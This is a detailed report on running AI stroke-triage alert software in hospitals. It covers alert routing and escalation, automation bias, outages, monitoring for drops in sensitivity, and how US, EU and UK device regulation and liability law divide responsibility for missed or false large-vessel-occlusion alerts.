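The US definition on FindLaw refers to "a designated list of clinicians", but the hospital has to decide who is on it. A useful test comes from the ACR's first practice parameter for imaging AI, announced in ACR (2026), which defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who is trained in using the software and could do the same work without it. A nurse who coordinates transfers may need to know about a suspected LVO, but should not judge the alert.

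A person's role can also determine when they are alerted. *CODE STROKE ALERT* describes an open-source messaging platform that notifies the stroke team, the neurointerventional specialist and the radiologist when a CT is complete. The platform doesn't notify the emergency department, the angiography team or the stroke ward at that point, because their staff don't need to review the images straight away. With LVO alerts, about half of which may be false, a hospital could also wait to notify the neurointerventional specialist until the neurologist has reviewed the scan.

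One person should be responsible for each alert, because if six people receive the same message, each may assume another has opened it. The radiologist should get the alert or a flag at the same time as the specialist, so that the faster route does not bypass the person who reads the scan.

*VALIDATE*, a study of 14,116 stroke alerts in 17 US states, provides a benchmark for the response time. At hospitals with Viz.ai's platform, the median time from an alert to the neurologist's first video login was two minutes, and three-quarters of logins came within four minutes. At the other hospitals, the median was three minutes, and three-quarters came within five. Hospital staff raised these alerts, and neurologists in a telestroke service responded, so a specialist asleep at home may take longer. Five minutes is a demanding but realistic first limit for responding.

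A hospital might use a schedule like this:

| Time since the alert | Step if nobody has opened the images |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The app alerts the on-call neurologist, who is responsible for responding, and the radiologist on duty |
| 5 minutes | The app repeats the alert and adds a named backup specialist |
| 8 minutes | The hospital operator phones the neurologist, the backup and the radiologist |
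| 12 minutes | The operator phones the neurointerventional specialist, and staff record the delay for review |

A shorter first limit would save time for some patients, but it would also wake the backup more often for false alerts. The clock should stop only when someone opens the images, since a person can acknowledge a message and fall asleep again. The operator's calls matter because a fault in the app would stop the repeated alert as well as the first one.

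### Reading every scan and settling disagreements

A radiologist should read every stroke CTA in full, with or without an alert, and within the same time limit as before the hospital installed the software. A department can check for delays by comparing how long unflagged stroke scans waited to be read before and after the launch. If they now wait longer, staff may be treating the absence of an alert as a negative result.

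Radiologists can protect their own judgement by reading the scan before they look at the software's result. Kim and colleagues told their readers to view the software's findings first, which may have strengthened the bias. But radiologists who read the scan first may hold on to their first opinion even when the software is right, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that detects brain bleeds, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

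A hospital therefore needs a rule for disagreements. If the software has sent an alert and the radiologist sees no LVO, a second physician, preferably a neuroradiologist or the neurologist already on the case, should look at the full images. That physician should check all the arteries, because the 2018 version of ContaCT does not show where it suspects a clot.

How much this rule helps depends on who read the scan first. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 brain bleeds on emergency CTs. The software flagged six of them but also raised 101 false alarms. Checking every disagreement would have found those six bleeds but required up to about 100 unnecessary second looks. That is a reasonable amount of extra work at night, when a resident may be reading alone. The attending radiologists, the senior doctors who check residents'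 work, missed none of the bleeds that the software flagged, so second looks at their readings would have found no more bleeds.

If the radiologist sees an LVO but the software sent no alert, the radiologist phones the specialist immediately, without a second look, and staff record the case as a software miss. Nobody should wait for a late alert or ask the radiologist to explain why the software didn't send one.

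Disagreeing with the software also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took extra effort. An app could let the specialist mark an alert as false with one tap, which would also supply data for monitoring. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 32% of clinicians said they felt legally vulnerable when they overruled the software. A written rule that the radiologist's reading prevails should help, although liability for an ignored alert is a separate question.

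### Outages and missing results

US rules make the ordinary standard of care the default for every case, so an outage should only slow the hospital down, provided the ordinary route still works. It may not, because radiologists who have grown used to the app may stop phoning specialists about LVOs, and the on-call number on the wall may be a year out of date. The hospital should therefore require radiologists to phone even when the app is working, although some calls will repeat what the specialist already knows.

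The outage plan should name the person who declares an outage and include a way to alert staff without the app. Until the service returns, the CT technologist could phone the radiologist as soon as each stroke CTA is complete, and the radiologist would phone the specialist with the result. A short planned shutdown once or twice a year, in daytime and with extra staff present, would show whether people still know the procedure.

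When the software restarts after an outage, it may work through a backlog and send alerts about patients doctors have already treated. Staff should mark these alerts as late or hold them back, and then check that a radiologist has read every scan from the outage. Late results also bother radiologists in ordinary use. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, seven of the 65 radiologists commented on delayed or missing output, and one feared that it could "frame" them.

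Smaller failures are common. At one of Kunst and colleagues' hospitals, the software produced no result for about one scan in nine, and to the specialist a missing result looks the same as a negative one. The ACR encourages manufacturers to show whether the software has processed or rejected a scan, and why.

This distinction seems to matter when a system withholds doubtful results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases in which the AI's prediction was wrong. Their diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions and 62% when the system withheld predictions it was unsure about. But withholding predictions also led to more missed diagnoses, perhaps because clinicians took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. When a stroke scan has not been analysed, the words "not analysed" should therefore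 appear beside it, and the radiologist on duty should get a message.

### Training

Everyone who receives alerts should learn which arteries the product covers, how often its alerts are false at their own hospital, and what to do when no alert arrives. Residents and new night staff need this training most, because inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow false findings in the experiments.

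Training should include cases the software got wrong. Kim and colleagues deliberately built trust by showing their readers five correct findings before the test, and Dratsch and colleagues did much the same with ten correct suggestions. A supplier's demonstration that contains only successes could build trust in the same way. A better session would include a missed M2 blockage, a false alert from a narrowed artery and a scan the software rejected, ideally all from the hospital's own records.

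*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, recommends a limited trial before full deployment. The first users' mistakes can then become teaching cases for everyone else. Training is unlikely to remove automation bias, because the readers in the mammography study were experts and still showed it. Training works best alongside rules that do not depend on anyone's alertness, such as the time limit for reading unflagged scans.

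### The burden of false alerts

False alerts take up fairly little time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which a false flag for a brain bleed added a median of 1 minute 14 seconds to the radiologist's reading. If a false LVO alert took as long, a hospital with 94 false alerts a year would lose about two hours. A specialist covering ten such hospitals would lose about 19 hours a year, over about 940 interruptions.

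The interruptions, broken sleep and doubt are a heavier burden. In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only 18.5% of radiologists found false alerts infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 31% said that frequent ones made them second-guess their decisions. A third thought the extra time outweighed the benefits. The software showed its findings while they read plain head CTs, so phone alerts might bother people more or less.

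Too many false alerts can lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond more slowly or stop responding. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* warns that this could delay care in a real emergency. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* linked fatigue to poor timing, time pressure and alerts that did not fit their role. Some felt little fatigue from useless alerts because they no longer relied on them. A stroke team that has stopped complaining about alerts may therefore be ignoring them.

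Response times are a better guide than complaints to whether the team trusts the alerts. If the median time to open an alert rises from two minutes to six over a year, or more alerts reach the backup specialist, the team is probably losing confidence. The hospital could then send alerts to fewer people or forward only scans from its stroke protocol to the software. Limiting the scans would raise the share of true alerts, but the software would no longer help patients whose stroke nobody suspected.

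Raising the threshold for an alert, where the supplier allows it, is riskier. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers in the breast-screening study want suppliers to minimise missed findings, because readers can dismiss false prompts. The researchers also don't want more prompts, since readers took 34 seconds over a case with four or more and 25 seconds over a case with none. Suppliers can't meet both requests without changing the algorithm, because lowering the threshold to catch more disease also produces more prompts.

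### Monitoring after launch

The software can get worse without anyone noticing, for example after the supplier releases a new version or the hospital replaces a scanner or changes how technologists inject the contrast. If a hospital sees 25 LVOs a quarter and sensitivity falls from 88% to 75%, the expected number of misses rises from about three a quarter to about six.

A fall in sensitivity is hard to tell from chance. If sensitivity is still 88%, about 7% of quarters will have six or more misses anyway. If it has fallen to 75%, about 10% of quarters will have three or fewer, which looks normal. The table shows how two simple rules would perform.

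| Rule | False alarm if sensitivity is still 88% | Chance of noticing a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate after 6 or more misses in a quarter | 7% of quarters | 62% in each quarter |
| Investigate after 18 or more misses in a year | 5% of years | 96% in each year |

The annual rule is reliable but slow. By the time it detected a fault, about 13 more patients than usual would have had a missed LVO. A sensible compromise is to look more closely when the quarterly rule is triggered, and to treat a trigger of the annual rule as strong evidence of a fault.

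Some other changes show up sooner. If the hospital performs 1,000 stroke CTAs a year and specificity falls from about 90% to 80%, false alerts rise from about 23 to 45 a quarter, far more than chance would explain. The total number of alerts, however, is a poor guide to sensitivity, because in the example it would fall by only about three a quarter, from roughly 45 to 42.

Retesting with old scans avoids much of the uncertainty. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends regular tests on a separate set of scans representative of each institution's patients, because even experienced radiologists may overlook a change after an update. A stroke centre could keep 100 CTAs with known LVOs and run each new version on them before using it. If the old version found 88 and the new one finds 75, the difference cannot come from a different mix of patients. The ACR expects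 manufacturers to notify customers before deploying a new version, and the purchase contract should require this notice. Old scans do not reveal faults caused by a new scanner or protocol, so the hospital should add recent ones every year.

To audit everyday cases, someone should list every LVO in the final radiology reports and the thrombectomy records each month, then check whether the software sent an alert, sent no alert or failed to analyse the scan. Comparing software results with reports is a common method among the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, though ten of them did no monitoring, mainly because many of their projects were still at an early stage. As in the local test before launch, a neuroradiologist should also reread a random sample of the scans that both the software and the radiologist classed as negative.

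Waiting for staff to report problems is not enough. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals typically report few of the adverse events involving medical devices. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring across several sites, warns that informal feedback and occasional audits may not reveal a problem promptly.

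Pooling data from several hospitals makes the numbers large enough to reveal a fall in sensitivity. Ten hospitals of the same size would together have about 250 LVOs a quarter, and a fall in sensitivity to 75% at all ten would raise expected misses from 30 to about 63. Chance would almost never produce that rise, so the network could detect a faulty update within a quarter, and probably within a month or two. But if sensitivity fell at only one of the ten, the total would rise from 30 to about 33, and nobody would notice. A network therefore needs to examine each hospital's results as well as the total, and to record which software version and scanners each one uses.

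In the United States, hospitals can pool results through Assess-AI, an ACR registry that covers LVOs and lets them compare themselves with others using AI for the same purpose. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each de-identified radiology report, and the registry checks whether the triage software's result matches. This saves a great deal of manual work, but the registry measures agreement with the report, which may be wrong. Staff can investigate mismatches locally.

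The hospital should decide in advance who reviews these results and what would make them switch the alerts off. The ACR recommends defined stop rules and a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders. For stroke, the group might suspend a new version that finds five fewer LVOs than the old one in the 100-scan test, or pause alerts from a scanner whose images the software keeps rejecting. Patients would then get ordinary care, which is safer than relying on a faulty system.

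A single serious miss also deserves a review, even if the quarterly figures look normal. Staff should establish whether the software received the scan, whether anyone took the lack of an alert as reassurance, and how long the radiologist took to read the scan. The FDA encourages health care providers to report known or suspected adverse events through its MedWatch programme. Manufacturers and user facilities such as hospitals also have mandatory reporting duties.

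## Assigning legal duties and liability

When a missed LVO harms a patient, courts decide who must pay compensation, while regulators decide whether a company may sell triage software and what it must test first. Courts have so far given almost no guidance on stroke alerts, so lawyers have to apply older rules about doctors, hospitals and products.

### What each party owes the patient

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and thereby caused harm. For a doctor, the standard is broadly what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. A product liability claim is against the manufacturer and depends on whether the product was defective.

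| Party | What it controls | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Algorithm, threshold, instructions, updates | Adequate testing, honest labelling, warnings about known limits, correction of faults |
| Hospital | Scan protocols, forwarding rules, on-call list, staffing | Installation that follows the labelling, trained staff, an ordinary route that still works |
| Radiologist | Reading of the scan | A competent reading of every scan and prompt notice of urgent findings |
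| Notified specialist | Response to the alert, advice on treatment and transfer | A response while on duty, review of the full images, a decision based on the whole patient |

In the United States, many radiologists work for independent groups. A hospital may still be liable for their mistakes if patients reasonably believed they were hospital staff.

The specialist's duty is the least clear, because an alert can arrive before the specialist has any relationship with the patient. Courts in many US states look for that relationship before finding a duty. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), however, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a hospital doctor who advised by phone on whether to admit a patient he had never met could owe her a duty, because harm from bad advice was foreseeable. A neurologist who opens the images and advises against a transfer would be in a similar position. A neurologist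 who never opened the message has given no advice, but agreeing to be on call may be enough to create a duty.

### The US authorisation route

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding review. A new type of device starts in class III, whatever its risk.

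Viz.ai asked the FDA in September 2017 to place ContaCT in a lower class through the De Novo route, which is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no earlier equivalent on the market. The FDA put the software in class II in February 2018. The special controls require the manufacturer to describe its algorithms and their limitations, fix its test plan in advance and include enough scans from important patient groups and scanner types. The labelling must cover user training, compatible scan protocols and situations in which the software may fail.

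The FDA order lists five risks, including clinicians using the output for diagnosis, and relies on the manufacturer's testing and labelling to control all five. None of the special controls requires a hospital to train its staff or a specialist to open the full images. Those duties come from other laws and professional standards.

Because the FDA has already classified this type of device, later products can use a shorter route, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question. The special controls still apply. Products cleared this way may not be equally accurate. In the San Jose comparison, two cleared products differed widely in the share of LVOs they found.

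A manufacturer that used the shorter 510(k) route usually cannot defeat a state-law claim just by pointing to its clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance did not bar a patient's state-law claims over a pacemaker part, partly because the process compares devices and does not establish that they are safe. The law is less settled for products that went through De Novo review, as ContaCT did.

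### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k) review. To qualify, a manufacturer of triage software would have needed one earlier clearance for a product of that type, a plan for monitoring after launch, and transparency and training measures, according to the FDA's notice (2025). The special controls would still have applied. A company with cleared software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays could therefore have begun selling an LVO product without FDA review.

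The petitioner argued that the review process keeps useful software from American patients. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition described manufacturers cutting functions from their products for the US market. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* adds that the country may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI assists with only about 1% of its diagnostic radiology tasks.

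The first Trump administration had already proposed permanent 510(k) exemptions that would have covered triage software, and the Biden administration withdrew the plan in April 2021, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510(k) Exemption Proposals* (2021). AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that critics had objected to errors in the plan and to its use of adverse-event reports as evidence.

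Most of the more than 45 comments on the new petition opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that the exemption would shift risk from developers to patients and clinicians, because radiology software can fail silently, for example by triaging a scan wrongly. The American College of Radiology (2026) reported that its members were concerned that hospitals would have to check the products themselves without being paid, which large centres might manage, while small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The College noted that an exemption would not directly change liability law but could influence how courts interpret the standard of care. It also proposed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, including public summaries of each product and compulsory participation in an independent registry.

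The FDA had to answer within 180 days, or the law would have treated the petition as granted. It denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reasoning that clearance of one product may not show that the manufacturer is proficient in the processes behind it, let alone those a future product would need. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual Digital Health Digest* (2026), the FDA also objected that manufacturers would decide for themselves which safeguards were enough.

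One test for an exemption is whether users can readily detect harmful changes in a device before they cause harm. The petition argued that radiologists could, because they see the images as well as the software's output. The FDA replied that nobody may know whether the reader and the software are right about a patient until after a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of a suspicious mammogram, where a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

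The FDA's answer also holds for stroke triage, although triage is a harder example because a competent reader can usually see an LVO on the CTA. A specialist who receives no alert has no images to check, and the radiologist discovers the miss only after the time has been lost. A fall in sensitivity is even harder to notice, because it can look like chance for months.

The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same statistic. Over several years, the FDA had put every 510(k) submission for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing. The FDA concluded that experienced manufacturers still need review, while Harrison.ai concluded that the agency asks for the wrong evidence. Judging between them requires knowing what changed during the holds. The reviews protected patients if manufacturers corrected inflated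 accuracy figures, but Harrison.ai's objection has some merit if they only supplied more paperwork.

The FDA instead suggested predetermined change control plans, which give a manufacturer advance permission to make specified updates without a new submission. The manufacturer of an LVO product could use such a plan to retrain its algorithm within agreed limits. The hospital should ask whether its product has one, because a plan would let the software change without another FDA review.

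### What adverse-event reports leave out

The petition also argued that there had been few adverse events with this kind of software. The FDA answered that performance failures such as false positives are not documented as adverse events, even when they put patients at risk (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The agency added that its own reviews may be one reason for the low number.

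US hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to it. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

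It can be unclear whether these rules require a report when the software misses an LVO. The labelling describes ordinary care as the default, so a hospital may conclude that the software did not contribute to a late diagnosis and file no report. But if a radiologist read the scan late because there was no alert, the software contributed, and the rules also count user error. A hospital that is unsure should report, because nobody else may be able to connect the missing alert with the injury.

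These gaps limit what studies of the reports can show. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for 823 devices cleared from 2010 to 2023, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of devices. For most products, the absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports about machine-learning devices. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% of events arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. The reports covered many kinds of device and can't be used to calculate a rate for stroke software, but they suggest that a hospital should investigate its forwarding rules and staff responses as closely as the algorithm.

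### Court cases and mock juries

*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed more than 800 US injury cases involving software and found few that concerned AI. The closest precedents for a stroke alert involve ordinary software or no software.

In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery when staff did not monitor her oxygen continuously. She blamed the design of the hospital's ordering software, which had scheduled the monitoring for later than her doctor intended. A federal appeals court decided that a jury should hear the claim. The case suggests that a manufacturer can face a claim over how its product passes on information, even if the product makes no diagnosis.

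In the same year, a Georgia jury awarded $75 million to Jonathan Buckelew, who has locked-in syndrome, an almost complete paralysis, after doctors failed to recognise his stroke in time. The jury assigned 60% of the responsibility to the emergency physician and 40% to the radiologist. The case involved a CTA and poor communication between doctors, but not triage software. It shows that a jury may divide the blame for a late diagnosis among several people.

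Mock-jury experiments offer some evidence of how an alert might change that division. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 73% sided with the patient when AI had detected it, 50% when the AI had also missed it, and 56% when there was no AI. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, so the software's miss did not clearly protect the radiologist. In the bleed case, participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled correct software if they knew how often the software raised false alarms.

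In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged doctors who accepted or rejected AI advice about a drug dose. Doctors were blamed less if they accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care did not reduce the blame.

Participants in these experiments read short descriptions, heard no expert witnesses and, unlike real juries, did not discuss the case before deciding. Neither experiment tested a phone alert. The results still suggest that the clinicians in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey who felt legally vulnerable when they overruled the software had good reason. A hospital can help them by recording its local false-alert rate and having doctors write down why they dismissed an alert.

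### European device and AI law

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation classifies software by how badly a wrong decision based on it could hurt a patient. EU guidance uses an international grid that combines the severity of the patient's condition with how the software's output is used. Under this grid, an alert that drives management in a critical condition would fall in class IIb. The manufacturer would then need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the device's performance and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The manufacturer must also have enough financial cover for potential product liability.

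The AI Act adds a second set of rules on top of medical device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI software is automatically a high-risk system if it is itself a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers had lobbied for a single set of requirements under device law, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that they did not get it.

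Article 14 of the AI Act will require manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 will require the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

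None of these duties applies to triage software as of December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Software already on the market by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include software for many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Hospitals and manufacturers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, although they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

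The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital's own oversight duties will probably remain even if the manufacturer's become lighter. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in preparation.

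### Automated decisions and defective products in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counted as such a decision when a lender drew strongly on it. Software can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a human step follows.

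van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, examines what this means for patients. One of her examples of partial automation is a heart monitor that detects an irregular rhythm and sends the data to a cardiologist, which is very similar to a stroke alert. She notes that the AI Act's right to an explanation excludes medical devices, and that patients have no specific right in EU law to refuse automated medical decisions. This leaves Article 22 as the main possibility.

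It is unclear whether Article 22 covers stroke triage. A hospital could argue that it doesn't, because an alert only adds a faster route and a doctor makes every treatment decision. This argument is strong for phone alerts, weaker for automatic reordering, which delays some patients' scans without anyone's approval, and weakest if staff treat the absence of an alert as a reason to wait. If Article 22 did apply, the hospital would need explicit consent or a law that permits the processing, along with safeguards, because the software uses health data. A patient who can't speak after a stroke can't give that consent, so the hospital would need such a law.

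The new Product Liability Directive matters more for compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Software installed earlier stays under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update could count as a new product. The new directive expressly includes software as a product, which the old one left unclear.

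Patients do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. The new directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, so a breach of Article 14 could help a patient once that article applies. For technically complex products, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer also remains responsible for updates under its control, including safety updates it failed to supply.

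National law still governs claims against hospitals and doctors. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people who sue for negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain will accept devices with the European CE mark until June 2030, according to Arnold & Porter, and the government has consulted on accepting them indefinitely. The EU's device rules apply in Northern Ireland. In England, NHS standards also require both the manufacturer and the hospital to assess the clinical risks of health software and keep a hazard log.

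The new EU directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but it is uncertain whether software supplied without a physical device counts as a product. Most patients would instead sue the NHS trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), the UK Supreme Court found a trust liable after a receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about how long he would wait. The duty of care therefore covers how a hospital runs its emergency queue, and this could be relevant if software reorders the queue.

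### An unflagged LVO read late

Suppose a CT angiogram ends at 2:10 a.m., no alert arrives, and a radiologist finds a large vessel occlusion at 3:25. The first records to check are the forwarding log and the software's result. If the scan never left the hospital's systems, the hospital is the most likely defendant. If the software rejected the scan, liability depends on whether the hospital used an unsuitable protocol and whether the manufacturer made the rejection visible.

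If the software analysed the scan and found nothing, a claim against the manufacturer would be difficult. ContaCT's test results imply that it misses about one LVO in eight, so a single miss does not prove a defect. The patient would have a better case with evidence that sensitivity had fallen after an update, or that the manufacturer knew of a weakness and left it out of the labelling. The hospital is more exposed to liability if its RIS shows that unflagged scans have waited longer since the launch, or that automatic reordering moved this scan down the list. The radiologist is at risk of liability if the scan was available and urgent but stayed unread without good reason.

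Proving that the delay caused the disability may be the hardest part of a claim. If the effect of delay is linear, as Thompson and colleagues assumed, an extra hour changes the outcome for about 16% of patients, far below the "more likely than not" standard that courts usually require. A patient would need stronger individual evidence, such as scans showing that treatable brain tissue died during that hour.

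Some courts will compensate a lost chance instead. Massachusetts accepted such claims for medical negligence in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), while Texas had rejected them in 1993 and the UK's House of Lords did so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Where a court allows them, damages are proportional to the chance lost, so losing a 16% chance of avoiding an injury valued at $3 million would lead to an award of about $480,000. The same delay could therefore result in a large award in one jurisdiction and nothing in another.

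### A true alert ignored

The on-call specialist is the most obvious defendant if the alert arrived during their shift and nobody opened the images. The delivery receipt, the time of first opening and the phone records would show whether this happened. If the specialist opened the images and wrongly dismissed them, liability depends on whether a competent colleague would have seen the LVO, perhaps on the same small screen. The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that a jury would judge the specialist more harshly because the software had correctly flagged the scan.

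The hospital may share the blame if it sent so many false alerts that staff stopped responding, or if it failed to name a backup. Its monitoring data could then count against it, since a year of rising response times would show that managers had reason to act. A written five-minute response limit can also help the patient's lawyer, because courts may accept internal rules as evidence of good practice. Hospitals can still set limits, but this risk is a reason to choose ones the team can meet.

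It is unsettled how far frequent false alerts excuse a specialist for ignoring one. Even at a hospital where half of all alerts are false, ignoring one is hard to defend, because opening the images takes a minute or two and a missed large vessel occlusion can disable the patient for life. The radiologist also remains responsible for reading the scan and phoning the specialist. If that call came within ten minutes, ignoring the alert may have made no difference.

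### A false alert and a needless transfer

In this case, the specialist or emergency physician who decided on the transfer is more exposed to liability than the manufacturer. ContaCT's conditions of use require the specialist to open the full images before making any care-related request, and the viewer's access log would record whether the specialist did so. The transfer record should give the reasons for the transfer, and US emergency-treatment law normally requires a physician to certify that the expected benefits of moving an unstable patient outweigh the risks.

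A false alert is not proof of a defect, because the labelling gives a specificity below 100%. A manufacturer would have a weaker defence if false alerts had risen sharply after an update, or if its app described a suspected large vessel occlusion as confirmed.

Many needless transfers lead to no successful claim because the patient suffers no lasting injury. The cost of a helicopter is not in itself damage under the EU directive. A claim could succeed if the patient deteriorates on the way, or if staff delay treating the actual illness, such as a seizure. It is less clear whether another patient could sue because the transfer took the last bed or ambulance. That patient would have to show that the decision was negligent and that a bed would otherwise have been free.

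A transfer can also be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the radiologist was unavailable and the full images suggested an LVO, waiting could have been riskier. The specialist's note from that night will be much better evidence of this than an explanation written after the complaint.

### A message to someone off duty

If an alert goes to a neurologist whose shift ended at 7 p.m. instead of the one on duty, the hospital is usually the most likely to be responsible, because it maintains the on-call list. US law requires hospitals with emergency departments to keep such a list. The important records are the on-call list, the app's recipient list, and the history of who changed either and when. If the on-call list was correct but the software used an old copy, the manufacturer or whoever connected the list to the app may be at fault.

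The off-duty neurologist probably has no legal duty to the patient if the message went unread. This is less certain if the neurologist opens the message, sees an LVO and assumes that a colleague has the alert too. A court that followed the reasoning in *Warren v. Dinter* might still require some advice or decision from the neurologist before it found a duty. Hospitals can avoid the problem by adding a button that forwards the alert to the specialist on duty and requiring anyone who opens an alert by mistake to use that button.

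The misdirected message caused little delay if the radiologist also phoned the right person promptly. If the radiologist skipped the call because the app appeared to have delivered the alert, the radiologist could be at fault, and so could the hospital if it tolerated skipping calls.

In all four cases, the hospital should keep the logs for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, because patients in many US states have two or three years, and sometimes longer, to bring a malpractice claim. Once staff learn of a serious case, they should preserve the original records, including the software version, before routine deletion.

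### Does the label decide who pays?

Software can't be sued or pay damages, so calling it autonomous does not make it legally responsible. The label could, however, move some responsibility to the manufacturer if the manufacturer accepts it. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. The company behind IDx-DR has taken on this responsibility. But IDx-DR makes a diagnosis without a specialist, whereas a radiologist reads every scan that a stroke triage product analyses. A stroke software company might therefore be responsible for which scans its software flags, but not for the radiologist's reading.

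The "notification-only" label has more legal weight, because intended use affects what the manufacturer must test and warn about. It gives the manufacturer a good defence against a specialist who ordered a transfer from a phone preview, but a weaker one against predictable misuse, such as use for diagnosis. The FDA named that risk when it classified the software and warned about it again in its 2022 letter. A manufacturer that promoted its alerts as a way to rule out an LVO would have trouble relying on a label that forbids that use.

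The label also does not make clinicians responsible for every error. Courts are more likely to consider who could have prevented the particular error than the system's advertised level of autonomy. A radiologist, for example, cannot correct a threshold that the manufacturer fixed, and a specialist cannot respond to a message that the hospital sent to someone else.

The hospital and manufacturer can settle part of this between themselves by including an indemnity in the purchase contract, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from specified faults. The hospital should look for an indemnity that covers defective updates and failed deliveries, and check that the manufacturer has the insurance to honour it. It should refuse a clause that makes it pay for every claim "arising from clinical use", since almost any injury from a stroke alert would fit that description.
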